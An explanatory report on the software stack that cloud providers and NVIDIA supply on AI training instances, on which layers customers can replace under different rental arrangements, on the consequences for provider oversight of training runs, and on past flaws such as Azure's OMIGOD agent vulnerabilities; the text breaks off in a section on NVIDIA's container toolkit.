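# Provider-supplied software on AI compute instances, and what it means for security and oversight of training

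## What software does a provider put on an AI compute instance?

Training a large AI model takes more computing hardware than most developers own, so many of them rent it. A compute provider is a firm that supplies this hardware, either to paying customers, as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud do, or to its own AI teams. Each machine a customer rents is called an instance, and it can be a whole physical server or a virtual machine that uses part of one. An instance for AI work includes accelerators, which are chips with many small processors that do simple arithmetic in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of these GPUs come from NVIDIA.

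A new instance usually starts from a machine image, a stored disk that already holds an operating system, drivers for the accelerators, networking software and the libraries in which people write training code. The supplied stack is everything that the provider or the chip maker sets up before the customer's own code arrives. Security engineers care about it because many customers run the same components, some of them with high privileges, so one flaw can affect all of those customers. People who work on AI regulation care about it because it is so close to the training run that it looks like a natural place from which to monitor or stop the run. Whether it can serve that purpose depends on who can change each layer, since a provider can't control customers with a convenience program that they can delete.

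*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers by securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers do and sometimes cutting customers off. Appendix A, which describes the technology that providers run, notes in one sentence that customer code often runs on top of or alongside standard packages, such as frameworks and programming interfaces, which the provider has "set up by default on each instance". On a current AWS image, these packages include a dozen major components and many minor ones.

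### Why providers install it

A GPU machine works only if components from several makers are compatible. The GPU driver, the privileged software through which the operating system and programs use the GPU, must be compatible with the machine's Linux kernel. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programs that run on its GPUs, needs a sufficiently recent driver. The framework (a library such as PyTorch or JAX, in which people write training code) is compiled for particular versions of CUDA. New chips require newer versions of all this software. For example, according to AWS, its P6-B200 instances, which have NVIDIA's B200 chips, need CUDA 12.9 or higher and a driver from the 570 series or newer.

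Mismatches occur even in images that providers assemble. When AWS released its first PyTorch 2.5 image for Amazon Linux 2023 in November 2024, it had to exclude the G4dn and G5 instance families. *Amazon Deep Learning AMI GPU PyTorch 2.5 (Amazon Linux 2023)* (2024) attributes this to the open-source version of NVIDIA's driver, which could prevent CUDA from starting on those machines when used with Linux kernel 6.1 or newer. The same fault affected Ubuntu 22.04 and recent SUSE releases, so a customer who had installed current software by hand could also have encountered it, with less idea of where to look for the cause.

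In September 2025, AWS left flash attention out of its image for PyTorch 2.8 because it had no official release for that version yet. Flash attention is a fast implementation of the attention operation used in transformer models. Without it, NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library falls back on an attention routine from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. That routine had a known bug on Blackwell, the chip generation of the B200. It could deadlock when using 8-bit numbers, causing the program on the GPU to hang. Upgrading PyTorch could therefore freeze a training run on Blackwell GPUs through two libraries that many customers never call directly. AWS advised affected customers to install flash attention themselves.

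AWS marks the kernel packages on the image so that routine system updates skip them, which keeps the installed software versions compatible. It recommends that customers update the kernel only if a security patch requires it. Customers can also install the software themselves. A guide on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, explains how to install the driver, CUDA and container software on Ubuntu. Other Linux distributions and Windows have separate guides, and the driver doesn't support G6f instances, which offer fractions of a GPU. The guide also refers readers to AWS's ready-made Deep Learning Amazon Machine Images (AMIs).

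Networking is a second reason for providers to supply software. Large training runs span many machines, and the traffic between them goes through special hardware that is easy to misconfigure. AWS's sample command for launching a P5 instance attaches 32 separate network cards. The image sets the library search paths in advance so that the communication software can find AWS's network plugin. A mistake in this setup often produces no error message. The communication library falls back on ordinary network sockets and the job runs far more slowly, which adds to the cost of renting the GPUs.

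Standard images probably also save the provider support work, since an engineer can reproduce a fault on a known set of versions. But one customer complained on AWS re:Post that scripts kept breaking when new images came out, and asked whether it was all "at the whim of AWS". On a PyTorch 2.7 image from May 2025, the default Python was 3.12 and the libraries were ready to use. On the June image, the default was 3.9 and PyTorch appeared to be missing. PyTorch may have been installed, because AWS now keeps it in a separate Python environment that the user has to activate. This is only one forum post, but it illustrates how much a customer's code can depend on defaults that the provider chooses.

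### The layers from the firmware up

The lowest layer is firmware, the small programs stored on the hardware itself. A server usually also has a management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own processor and network connection, which works even while the main machine is off. The server maker writes the controller's software, or the provider does if it designs its own boards. Anyone with access to the controller can cut the power, restart the machine or replace firmware, and on rented hardware the provider normally keeps that access. GPUs have their own firmware. NVIDIA writes and signs the firmware for its GPUs, and on recent data-centre chips the driver includes some of it and loads it onto the GPU at start-up.

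The next layer is the hypervisor, which divides a physical server into virtual machines and keeps them apart. AWS and Google base theirs on KVM, which is part of Linux, while Microsoft wrote its own, Hyper-V. The provider installs the hypervisor on its side of the server, called the host, and the operating system the customer uses is called the guest. The hypervisor has more privileges than anything in the guest. It can pause or stop the guest and, unless special hardware encrypts the guest's memory, read that memory. On large AI instances, however, the provider typically passes the entire GPU through to the guest. The guest's driver then commands the chip directly, and the hypervisor does little more than limit which parts of the server's memory the chip can reach.

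Heim and colleagues note that a customer running large AI jobs usually has its servers to itself, so sharing a machine among different customers, the classic purpose of virtualisation, matters less than sharing it among one customer's workloads. Virtualisation still isolates the provider from the customer. They describe two options for a single-tenant server. The provider can keep a hypervisor in place and use it to offer extra security, network configuration and software management. Or it can rent out the server as bare metal, with no provider hypervisor beneath the operating system, which makes the customer responsible for all the software. Even on bare metal, the provider controls the network.

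The guest operating system runs above the hypervisor, or directly on the hardware if there isn't one. For AI training it is nearly always Linux. Open-source developers write the kernel, the core that manages memory and hardware. A distributor such as Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, then packages it and builds a variant for AWS, which AWS puts on the image. The kernel has the highest privilege inside the guest. Linux also has an administrator account, root, which can change the kernel and everything above it. On an ordinary rental, the customer controls that account.

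NVIDIA's GPU driver has two parts. A kernel module runs inside the Linux kernel with full kernel privileges, so a fault in it can crash or compromise the whole guest. A library loads into each program that uses the GPU and has only that program's privileges. NVIDIA writes both parts, and whoever builds the image installs them.

A provider agent is a background program that links the guest to the provider's management services. On AWS this is the Systems Manager agent, which AWS writes and places on the image. The agent connects out to the Systems Manager service, checks for pending commands and carries them out, such as installing a patch, taking an inventory of software or opening a terminal session. In normal use those commands come from someone with the right permissions in the customer's own account, but AWS's code executes them as root on the customer's machine.

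Many teams package their training code as a container, a bundle of a program and the files it needs, which shares the guest's kernel instead of bringing its own. A container can't access the GPU by default. When someone starts a container that requests a GPU, NVIDIA's container toolkit sets up access before the container's own program begins. It gives the container access to the device files that represent the GPU and makes the guest's copy of the driver library available inside, so that the library matches the kernel module outside. These steps require administrator rights on the guest. Permission to start containers can also give users broad control of the guest. NVIDIA's setup guide *NGC on Google Cloud Platform Virtual Machines* has users add themselves to the "docker" group, whose members effectively have root access on a standard Docker installation.

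The remaining supplied libraries run with the permissions of whichever user starts them. CUDA comes with mathematical libraries from NVIDIA, including cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and cuDNN for neural-network operations. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, moves data between GPUs. The versions of these libraries also have to match one another. AWS's *Release Notes Archive* lists a September 2025 image with two CUDA versions, 12.9 and 13.0, each with its own separately compiled copy of NCCL. The framework, such as PyTorch or JAX, runs on top of these libraries. PyTorch began at Meta and is now an open-source project with many contributors, while JAX comes from Google.

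The word "scheduler" can refer to two programs. The provider's scheduler runs outside the instance. According to Heim and colleagues, it accepts requests from customers, issues instances and assigns hardware to them, while a companion system tracks machine health (power consumption, temperature, network status); the provider also learns from these systems whom to bill for what. A job scheduler, such as the open-source Slurm, runs on the customer's cluster. It usually has a root-level service on every machine, which launches the customer's script under an ordinary user account. The script is the only layer that the customer always writes, and it needs no special privileges.

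### What one image contains

AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.12 (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260718* (2026) lists the software versions on an image dated 18 July 2026. ("OSS" refers to the open-source variant of NVIDIA's kernel module.) The table compares this image with an older one, from AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.7 (Ubuntu 22.04) 20251228* (2025), and with the container in NVIDIA's *CUDA DL Release 26.02*. A dash means the published list gives no version for that component.

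| Component | Author | AWS image, 28 December 2025 | AWS image, 18 July 2026 | NVIDIA container 26.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Canonical, open-source developers | Ubuntu 22.04.5 | Ubuntu 24.04.4 | Ubuntu 24.04 |
| Linux kernel | Canonical, open-source developers | 6.8.0-1044-aws | 6.17.0-1019-aws | — |
| GPU driver | NVIDIA | 580.105.08 | 595.71.05 | — |
| Systems Manager agent | AWS | 3.3.2299.0 | 3.3.4793.0 | — |
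| containerd (runs containers) | Open-source developers | 2.2.1 | 2.2.6 | — |
| Container toolkit | NVIDIA | 1.18.1 | 1.19.1 | — |
| CUDA | NVIDIA | 12.8 | — | 13.1.1 |
| cuDNN | NVIDIA | — | — | 9.19.0 |
| NCCL | NVIDIA | — | — | 2.29.2 |
| GDRCopy (fast copies to and from GPU memory) | NVIDIA | 2.5.1 | 2.5.2 | 2.5.1 |
| Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) software | AWS | 1.45.0 | 1.47.0 | — |
| AWS OFI NCCL (network plugin) | AWS | 1.17.2 | 1.18.0 | 1.17.0 |
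| PyTorch | Open-source developers | 2.7 | 2.12 | — |

The July image does contain CUDA, despite the dash. According to AWS's *Amazon Deep Learning OSS AMI GPU PyTorch 2.12 (Ubuntu 24.04)*, CUDA and its related libraries have been installed inside the PyTorch environment instead of at system level since PyTorch 2.9, which makes the image smaller. Because CUDA now comes with the framework, a customer who switches to a different PyTorch environment may replace CUDA too.

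The agent, the EFA software and the network plugin are the only items in the table that are AWS's own work. The rest comes from NVIDIA or open-source projects, and AWS chooses versions that run together, which takes substantial work. Between the previous release and the July one, more than sixty packages changed version. Eight of them moved to an older version, and AWS notes that some dependencies need a downgrade to stay compatible. The list of changes also includes software that no training run needs, such as a text editor, a boot-screen theme, support for Windows-formatted disks and a software kit for Databricks, a data-processing company. A remote-login server and a plugin for Inspector, Amazon's vulnerability scanner, are also on the list.

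The framework and the layers below it are updated on separate schedules. A later image, in AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.9 (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260815* (2026), pairs an older PyTorch with a newer driver (595.91.07) and a newer container toolkit (1.20.0). AWS also publishes images with no framework in their main software list. AWS's *Deep Learning Base OSS Nvidia Driver GPU AMI (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260814* (2026) has the same driver with four versions of CUDA, from 12.8 to 13.2. This works because NVIDIA's newer drivers still support programs built for older CUDA releases, though older drivers support programs built for newer releases only within limits. The base image also includes DCGM, NVIDIA's tool for monitoring GPU health and use.

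NVIDIA's container covers only the upper part of the stack. It has an Ubuntu file system but, like any container, uses the kernel of the machine it runs on. The GPU driver must also come from that machine, so NVIDIA publishes the driver requirements separately. NVIDIA lists the libraries in much more detail than AWS does, down to the profiling tools. The container also includes AWS's network plugin, so that the same package can run on Amazon's network hardware. A customer who runs this container on the July image has two versions of the plugin, 1.17.0 inside the container and 1.18.0 outside it.

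Google Cloud customers can start from a machine image that NVIDIA built. NVIDIA publishes these images for instances with A100, V100 or T4 GPUs, which are all fairly old chips. The customer launches one from Google's marketplace, logs in and downloads containers from NVIDIA's catalogue. NVIDIA's *NGC on AWS Virtual Machines* describes the same arrangement on Amazon's machines. In both cases NVIDIA supplies the guest's software and the cloud company supplies the layer beneath it. Some of the launch settings on Google Cloud still involve Google's layer. One determines what happens to the instance when Google does maintenance on the host, and the value in NVIDIA's guide is "TERMINATE". Another gives the instance an identity with permission to write logs and monitoring data to Google's services.

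### One training step, down the layers and back

Suppose a customer's script contains the line `y = x @ W`, which multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights, and both matrices have 8,192 rows and columns. Each of the 8,192² entries in the result needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, so the line requires 2 × 8,192³ operations, or about 1.1 trillion. A GPU that sustains 500 trillion operations a second computes the result in about two milliseconds.

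Python does little more than pass the call to PyTorch's compiled core, which checks where the matrices are and what number format they use, records the operation for later use, and selects an implementation. For a matrix product on an NVIDIA GPU, PyTorch usually uses cuBLAS, which selects a compute kernel suited to the sizes of the matrices. Heim and colleagues define a compute kernel, which is unrelated to the Linux kernel, as a small program that carries out one specific task on the accelerator's cores. The chip maker often supplies these programs, but a compiler such as Triton can generate them, and customers can write their own.

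CUDA then passes the launch to the part of the driver that runs inside the program. This library writes a command into a queue in memory, specifying which compute kernel to run, how to spread it over the cores and where the matrices are. It then sets a register on the GPU to signal that work is waiting. The privileged part of the driver set up the queue when the program started, and it ordinarily takes no part in individual launches. Neither the Linux kernel nor the hypervisor processes each multiplication as a separate request. The GPU fetches the command, divides the product into tiles and works on many of them at once. Meanwhile, Python queues the next operation. It waits for the GPU only when it needs a number back, for instance to print the loss, which measures the model's error.

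The line `loss.backward()` starts a second round of work that follows the same route. PyTorch goes backward through the operations it recorded and computes the gradients, which are how the loss would change with each weight. This layer needs two more matrix products, xᵀG for the weights and GWᵀ to continue the calculation in the previous layer, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to `y`. Each takes as many operations as the original product, which brings the layer's total to about 3.3 trillion per step.

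In the simplest form of parallel training, every GPU has a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from different data. Training needs the average of these gradients, which for N GPUs is (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N. For this one layer, each gradient has 67 million entries, or 134 megabytes at two bytes per entry. PyTorch calls NCCL to do the averaging, through an operation called all-reduce. One common method arranges the GPUs in a ring and cuts each gradient into N pieces. In each of the first N − 1 rounds, every GPU passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. Each GPU then has one piece of the complete sum, and another N − 1 rounds pass the finished pieces around the ring. Each GPU sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, or about 252 megabytes for sixteen GPUs on two machines. Adding GPUs increases the number of rounds, but the amount each GPU sends always stays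 below twice the size of the gradient.

The two halves of all-reduce, reduce-scatter and all-gather, are also used separately in training methods that split a model's weights among GPUs because one GPU can't hold them all. AWS includes test programs for all three operations on its PyTorch 2.8 image so customers can check the network before paying for a long run.

Inside one machine, NCCL sends the pieces over NVIDIA's direct links between GPUs. To send them to another machine, it calls the network plugin, which is AWS's own code. The plugin translates NCCL's requests into a form that EFA, Amazon's network adapter for large parallel jobs, can handle. On suitable instances, the adapter then reads the gradient directly from GPU memory and sends it, without copying it through the processor's main memory or calling the Linux kernel for each message. It isn't always obvious which copy of the plugin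 is running. In the image that AWS's *Amazon Deep Learning AMI GPU PyTorch 2.6 (Ubuntu 22.04)* describes, PyTorch includes its own copy and uses it instead of the one in the system directory.

When the averages are back, the optimiser, another part of PyTorch, moves each weight a small distance against its gradient. In the simplest version, W becomes W − ηg, where g is the average gradient and η is a small step size. The optimiser does this with a few more compute kernels, launched in the same way. Every GPU now has identical weights again, and the script goes on to the next batch of data. The Systems Manager agent, the one program on the image meant to connect the machine to AWS's management services, plays no part in any of this. The GPU's hardware counters hold a closer record of the arithmetic. Heim and colleagues explain that the chip makers' monitoring tools use these counters to measure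 which cores are active, whether they run at full capacity and how much data moves in and out of the chip's memory.

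## How much of the supplied software can a customer replace?

A customer who starts an ordinary AWS instance from the July 2026 image has root access to it, so they can delete the Systems Manager agent, install a different GPU driver or start over from another image. A customer who trains a model through an API can't do any of this, because the provider doesn't give them a login on the machine that holds the GPUs. The type of rental therefore determines which parts of the supplied software a provider could rely on to monitor or limit a training run.

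A party controls a layer if it can change it or keep it as it is without the other party's cooperation. A default is software that the provider installs but the customer can remove or alter. A control keeps working even when the customer wants to remove it, so it has to be somewhere the customer can't remove or alter it.

### Who controls each layer

Besides bare metal and ordinary virtual machines, providers offer three arrangements in which they run more of the software. In a managed cluster, the provider sets up a group of machines and connects them to a system that distributes jobs, usually Slurm or Kubernetes (an open-source program that starts and restarts containers across many machines). A managed training service starts the machines, runs the customer's code on them and shuts them down afterwards. With a training API, the customer's program runs on the customer's own computer and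 requests individual training steps, which the provider's code carries out.

| Layer | Bare metal | Virtual machine with root | Managed cluster | Managed training service | Training API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network between machines | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Management controller and server firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | None | Provider | Provider, if there is one | Provider, if there is one | Provider, if there is one |
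| Operating system and kernel | Customer | Customer | Both | Provider | Provider |
| GPU driver | Customer | Customer | Both | Provider | Provider |
| Provider agent | Customer | Customer | Both | Provider | Provider |
| Container toolkit | Customer | Customer | Both | Provider | Provider |
| Job scheduler | Customer | Customer | Both | Provider | Provider |
| CUDA libraries and framework | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer, if they bring a container | Provider |
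| Code that computes gradients and updates weights | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Training loop and choice of data | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

"Both" means that the provider chooses the software each machine starts with and the customer, who has root access, can change it afterwards, although some changes would break the cluster. The two managed columns are based on AWS's SageMaker services, and the last column is based on Tinker, a training API from Thinking Machines Lab. Other providers divide some of this control differently.

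The first two columns correspond to the two options that Heim and colleagues describe for a single-tenant server, bare metal and a provider-run hypervisor. With a hypervisor, a customer who has root in the guest can rewrite the guest's kernel but can't change the hypervisor. On bare metal, the customer is responsible for the software, including whatever the provider's image contained at the start, so the provider can't count on any program of its own running on the server's main processors. The provider still controls the network, which is important for a large training run because the machines have to exchange gradients at every step, and that traffic goes through switches the customer can't log in to.

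### Bringing images, drivers and containers

Replacing the supplied software on a virtual machine is routine. AWS has instructions for installing the driver and CUDA by hand, and even the guest's starting software can come from a third party, as with NVIDIA's images on Google Cloud. Replacement is harder on managed clusters, because the provider has to keep many machines working together and so has more reason to insist on its own software.

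In August 2025, AWS began to let customers of HyperPod, its managed cluster service for large training jobs, supply their own machine images. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports custom AMIs (Amazon Machine Images)* (2025), customers must build on HyperPod's public base images so that the images stay compatible with the libraries for distributed training and the cluster's management functions.

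The condition allows many kinds of changes. AWS's *Custom Amazon Machine Images (AMIs) for SageMaker HyperPod clusters* lists customised drivers, security agents and a company's proprietary libraries among the possibilities. The procedure is also fairly simple. A customer can launch an instance from the base image, change whatever they like and save the result as a new image. They can also automate the process with Packer, an open-source image builder, or with AWS's own tool. AWS's *Build a custom AMI* recommends no particular method. The customer can encrypt the new image with a key that they manage.

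AWS's programming interface checks that a custom image is compatible with HyperPod. But this check can't establish what a machine will contain after it starts, because customers can log in and act as root. HyperPod runs the customer's set-up scripts as root when a machine joins the cluster, so AWS's *Developing lifecycle scripts interactively on a HyperPod cluster node* recommends that customers log in to a machine and test their scripts as root.

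For Slurm clusters, AWS has since added a default configuration that makes those scripts unnecessary. The customer gets it by leaving one block out of the request that creates the cluster, according to AWS's notice about clusters with continuous provisioning. Customers who want the standard set-up plus a few changes can name an extension script, which runs once the standard set-up has finished. Those who need full control over provisioning can still replace the set-up entirely with custom scripts, which remain "fully supported" according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports AMI-based node lifecycle configuration for Slurm clusters* (2026).

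In a managed training service, the customer can usually replace the software inside the container but not the software outside it. Barking Iguana's *Bringing Your Own Container to SageMaker*, a post on a personal engineering blog, describes how this works for SageMaker training jobs. The customer uploads a container image to Amazon's registry and gives the service permission to fetch it. When the job starts, software inside the container has to read the job's settings from a file at a fixed location, find and launch the training script, and capture its output. AWS offers a toolkit that does this, but it is only a few hundred lines of Python and customers can write their own version, so very little of the software inside the container has to come from AWS.

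A customer who brings their own container can replace PyTorch, NCCL and CUDA, but not the GPU driver, because a container uses the driver of the machine it runs on. The CUDA version must therefore be one that the provider's driver supports.

### How Google moved the line on its TPUs

A provider can also change who controls a layer without changing the hardware. Google did this with its tensor processing units (TPUs), the accelerators it designs. In the original Cloud TPU service, customers never logged in to the TPU host, the server physically attached to the chips. They rented one or more separate virtual machines, and programs on these machines sent work to the host over the data-centre network using gRPC, a protocol that lets a program call functions on another computer. SkyPilot's *Cloud TPU*, part of the documentation for an open-source tool that runs jobs on many clouds, calls the old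 host "inaccessible" to the user. Customers could have root access to their own virtual machines but could not inspect or alter the software on the host.

Google announced a different design in *New Cloud TPU VMs make training your ML models on TPUs easier* (Spiridonov, 2021). The customer's virtual machine would run on the TPU host itself, and the customer would have root on it and could install any code. Google also put a shared library called libtpu on the machine that outside developers could use to connect their own frameworks to the chips. The developers of Julia, a programming language for scientific computing, were already using it to build a new TPU integration.

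Spiridonov gave ease of use, speed and cost as the reasons. Code no longer had to make round trips across the network to reach the chips. Customers who had rented a fleet of machines just to feed data to the TPU hosts could do that work on the hosts instead. Gridspace, a company that analyses voice calls, reported that its training ran twice as fast on TPUs of the same size.

TPU machines are now ordinary virtual machines in Compute Engine, Google's general rental service. Google Cloud's *TPU resources in Compute Engine* recommends this service for customers who want direct control of the machine or their own operating system images. The older Cloud TPU interface gets only bug fixes and security updates. Google offers its newer chips, beginning with the TPU7x (also called Ironwood), only through Compute Engine or its managed Kubernetes service. Customers can't transfer existing TPU resources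 from the old interface, so they have to rewrite their scripts, delete the resources and create them again.

Very large jobs are an exception. Google groups TPU chips into slices, whose chips communicate over a dedicated fast interconnect. A customer who wants to join several multi-host slices into one job has to use managed Kubernetes, because Compute Engine doesn't support this. Customers with the largest runs may therefore, for engineering reasons, have a more managed arrangement than customers with smaller ones.

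In the original design, Google ran software beside the accelerator that no customer could modify, which is what a control needs. Google gave this up in a product update meant to make the service faster and cheaper. The update would have removed the basis for any oversight scheme that relied on the old TPU host, even if no customer had tried to evade it. However, Google could still offer its newest chips only under the new arrangements, and customers had to accept that. A provider can choose which arrangements it sells without relying on any program inside the instance.

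### What a training API leaves to the customer

Customers can replace less of the software when they use a training API. Thinking Machines Lab launched one called Tinker in 2025, which customers use to fine-tune existing open-weight models (models whose weights have been published). The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says these models range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The customer writes an ordinary Python loop that calls four main functions and can run on a computer with no GPU.

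`forward_backward` sends the service a batch of examples and the name of a loss function. Tinker's machines run the model on the examples, calculate the loss and the gradients, and add the gradients to any they already hold. `optim_step` sends settings such as the learning rate, and the service uses the accumulated gradients to update the weights. `sample` generates text from the current model, and `save_state` stores a checkpoint. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*, the service executes requests in the order the customer submits them, so the loop can request the weight update before the gradients are ready.

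In the ordinary training step, `loss.backward()` set off work in PyTorch, CUDA, the driver and NCCL, all on machines where the customer might have root access. With Tinker, the equivalent line sends a message over the internet, and the provider runs all of those layers. Thinking Machines Lab says it has twice moved Tinker to newer GPUs without downtime and that it updates the software without pausing customers' runs. By contrast, the AWS customer whose scripts broke when the default Python version changed could at least see the change and reverse it.

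The customer still has a good deal of control over the mathematics. If none of the built-in loss functions is suitable, they can write their own and run it on their own computer. The service calculates the log-probability ℓᵢ that the model gives to each target token i (a token is a word or part of a word) and returns these values. The customer's code works out a loss L from them. Training then needs the gradient of L with respect to the model's weights θ, which the chain rule splits into two parts:

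∇L(θ) = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ℓᵢ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

The customer's computer can calculate each ∂L/∂ℓᵢ, one number per token, without having the model. Only the provider can calculate each ∇ℓᵢ(θ), because that requires a backward pass through the whole model. If the customer sends back one weight per token, the service can complete the calculation without receiving the formula for L. Thinking Machines Lab says that when a custom loss runs on the customer's side, the server receives only the model's input, the target tokens and their weights. Other data that the loss uses, such as a set of target probabilities, stays on the customer's computer. Customers can also have the server run some custom losses in a single pass, in which case the server receives all the data for the loss.

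The customer can't choose which weights to train. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the service does only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), not full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns and a typical rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. Together they have 2 × 8,192 × 32 entries, or about 524,000, compared with 67 million in W, so the customer trains less than 1 per cent as many numbers as W contains.

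This restriction comes from Thinking Machines Lab and isn't inherent in training APIs. A training server described in Together AI's *API Reference* accepts the same `forward_backward` and `optim_step` calls and lets the user open either a LoRA session or one that trains all the weights. Baseten's Loops service, which uses the same function names, is also for LoRA.

The weights stay on the provider's servers during training. A Tinker checkpoint has an address on the service, and the customer can set it to expire after one hour to ten years, or never. To use a model elsewhere, the customer exports it in a standard format and downloads it. The customer can have the service encrypt the exported files so that only holders of particular private keys can open them. Encryption protects the exported copy, but it can't hide the weights from the provider while the provider's GPUs are training them.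 Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow downloads for open models on the company's list, but not for the company's own models unless it agrees in writing.

Training data also has to leave the customer's computer, at least as tokens, which anyone with the model's tokeniser can turn back into text. The company promises not to train its own models on customers' content, but reserves the right to review it for compliance with its terms. It may also store the content on other firms' infrastructure, so a Tinker customer may depend on those firms as well.

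### What a default can tell a provider

Suppose a provider added a small reporting program to its standard machine image to learn which customers were training large models. On bare metal, a virtual machine or a managed cluster, customers with root could delete the program, or keep it running and change what it reports. The provider would therefore get reliable information only about customers who did neither.

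Perhaps few customers would bother to replace the supplied software. Standard images spare them the work of resolving version conflicts, of which AWS's release notes list many, and a provider's support engineers may be less willing to help with a machine they don't recognise. When AWS explained why it introduced custom images, it said that customers often struggled with set-up scripts, which slowed deployment and left the machines in a cluster inconsistent with one another. People who find it that hard to change the default will often keep it.

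The objection is probably right about most customers, but an oversight scheme is meant for a minority of them. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, ten of whom want to hide a training run. If 900 of the other 990 keep the reporting program but only one of the ten does, the program covers 90 per cent of customers but only 10 per cent of the runs it was meant to find. Even a precise figure for how many customers stay on the default wouldn't show how many of those runs are covered, because it would mostly count people with nothing to hide. Heim and colleagues point out that frontier AI involves only a limited number of customers, primarily large corporations. Such firms employ engineers who can build a custom image, and they have more to gain from using one.

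In the example, nine of the 99 customers without the program are hiding something. That is one in eleven, compared with one in a hundred among all customers, so a missing program would be a useful lead if the provider could detect its absence from outside the guest. But plenty of customers have innocent reasons to change an image, and AWS advertises custom images to companies with strict security and compliance rules. Also, once customers learn that a missing program attracts attention, those with something to hide will leave it in place and falsify its reports.

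A provider could instead make the program compulsory. HyperPod's rule about base images is a small example. It controls how a cluster starts, and AWS enforces it through its own interface, which customers can't edit, rather than through anything in the image. To control what the machines do afterwards, AWS would have to take root access away from the customer, as managed training services normally do, or find a way to verify the software on a machine that the customer still administers.

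Customers who disliked the change could move to a less managed arrangement, such as renting ordinary instances and running Slurm on them. Tinker's customers could do the same. Their provider controls the software more tightly than any other in the table, but only for customers adapting existing models. Training a frontier model from scratch requires setting every weight, which Tinker's LoRA training can't do. Heim and colleagues assume that such large-scale workloads run on dedicated single-tenant servers, where the customer can control everything from the kernel up.

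## How have flaws in supplied software exposed customers?

Customers who keep a provider's software are exposed to its flaws. In September 2021, many companies that rented Linux machines from Microsoft learned that the machines contained a management program they had never heard of. In some set-ups, an attacker could use it to run commands as root over the internet. Researchers have since found serious flaws in software that connects containers to GPUs and in software that monitors GPUs.

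Flaws in supplied software can cause three kinds of harm. An outsider may break into a customer's machine. One customer may gain access to another's data or models, although keeping customers apart is a large part of what a provider sells. Or the provider may lose the ability to monitor its own machines.

A publicly known flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how much damage the flaw could do on an affected machine, not how many machines have the flaw or whether anyone has used it in an attack.

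### The agent Azure customers didn't know they had

Open Management Infrastructure (OMI) is an open-source provider agent for Linux and Unix machines. Microsoft used it to manage settings and collect logs on Azure virtual machines, and installed it when a customer switched on a service such as Log Analytics or Azure Diagnostics. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the flaws in OMI, reported in *OMIGOD* that it ran as root and that any user on the machine could send it requests. Azure's web portal didn't mention OMI, so customers couldn't easily find out which of their machines ran it. iTnews' *Azure drops vulnerable bots in customer environments by default* reported that only 20 contributors developed it.

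Wiz found four flaws in Azure's OMI agent. The worst, CVE-2021-38647, has a severity of 9.8 in CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Azure OMI Agents* (2021). OMI initially recorded the sender of each request as user number 0, which is root on Linux, and was supposed to replace that number after checking the sender's password. Some requests got through without the check, so OMI carried them out as root.

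The other three flaws allowed an ordinary user on the machine to become root. One had almost the same effect as the remote flaw but a different cause. OMI has a front end with few privileges, which receives requests, and a back end that carries them out as root. The back end can't identify the sender of a request and relies on the front end to do so. The front end passed on many types of request without checking the sender, and the record of who sent them still listed root.

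An attacker who became root had full control of the guest, including any training data, model checkpoints and passwords on it, and could then attack other machines. But attackers could use the remote flaw only if OMI accepted connections from the network. Microsoft's *Additional Guidance Regarding OMI Vulnerabilities within Azure VM Management Extensions* (2021) has 17 entries for affected products, and only four were exposed to the remote flaw. For the other 13, an attacker first needed another way into the machine, such as a weakness in a web application.

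Wiz found that over 65 per cent of the Azure customers it sampled were vulnerable. This figure covers all four flaws, so the share exposed to remote attack was probably much smaller. Attackers still began targeting the remote flaw within days. SecurityWeek's *Mirai Botnet Starts Exploiting OMIGOD Flaw Microsoft Issues More Guidance* describes attempts to exploit it by Mirai, a malicious program that gathers hijacked machines into a network. After getting in, Mirai closed one of OMI's network ports, which kept other attackers out.

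Wiz had reported the flaws to Microsoft on 1 June. A change that fixed all four appeared in OMI's public code on 12 August, but Microsoft didn't release the fixed version until 8 September. For almost four weeks, attackers could have worked out the flaws by reading the change, while customers had no official release to install.

Microsoft at first left it to customers to update OMI on their machines, although, as Wiz's *The cloud gray zone* points out, they didn't know they had the agent. Microsoft updated the machines behind services that included OMI by default, and by 30 September it had finished automatic updates for most of the affected Azure products. Customers whose settings blocked these updates still had to install them themselves. Microsoft suggested searching records of the commands OMI had run for signs that someone had already used the remote flaw, but this helped only customers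 who had been keeping such records.

Wiz later found similar agents at other major cloud providers and started a public list of them. One of these, AWS's Systems Manager agent, fetches its own commands, so it doesn't need to accept connections from unknown machines as OMI did in its riskiest configurations. But a flaw in how it handles those commands as root could be just as damaging.

### One toolkit at many providers

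NVIDIA's container toolkit needs administrator rights to set up a container's access to the GPU. The container should be able to use the GPU but not to change the machine it runs on.

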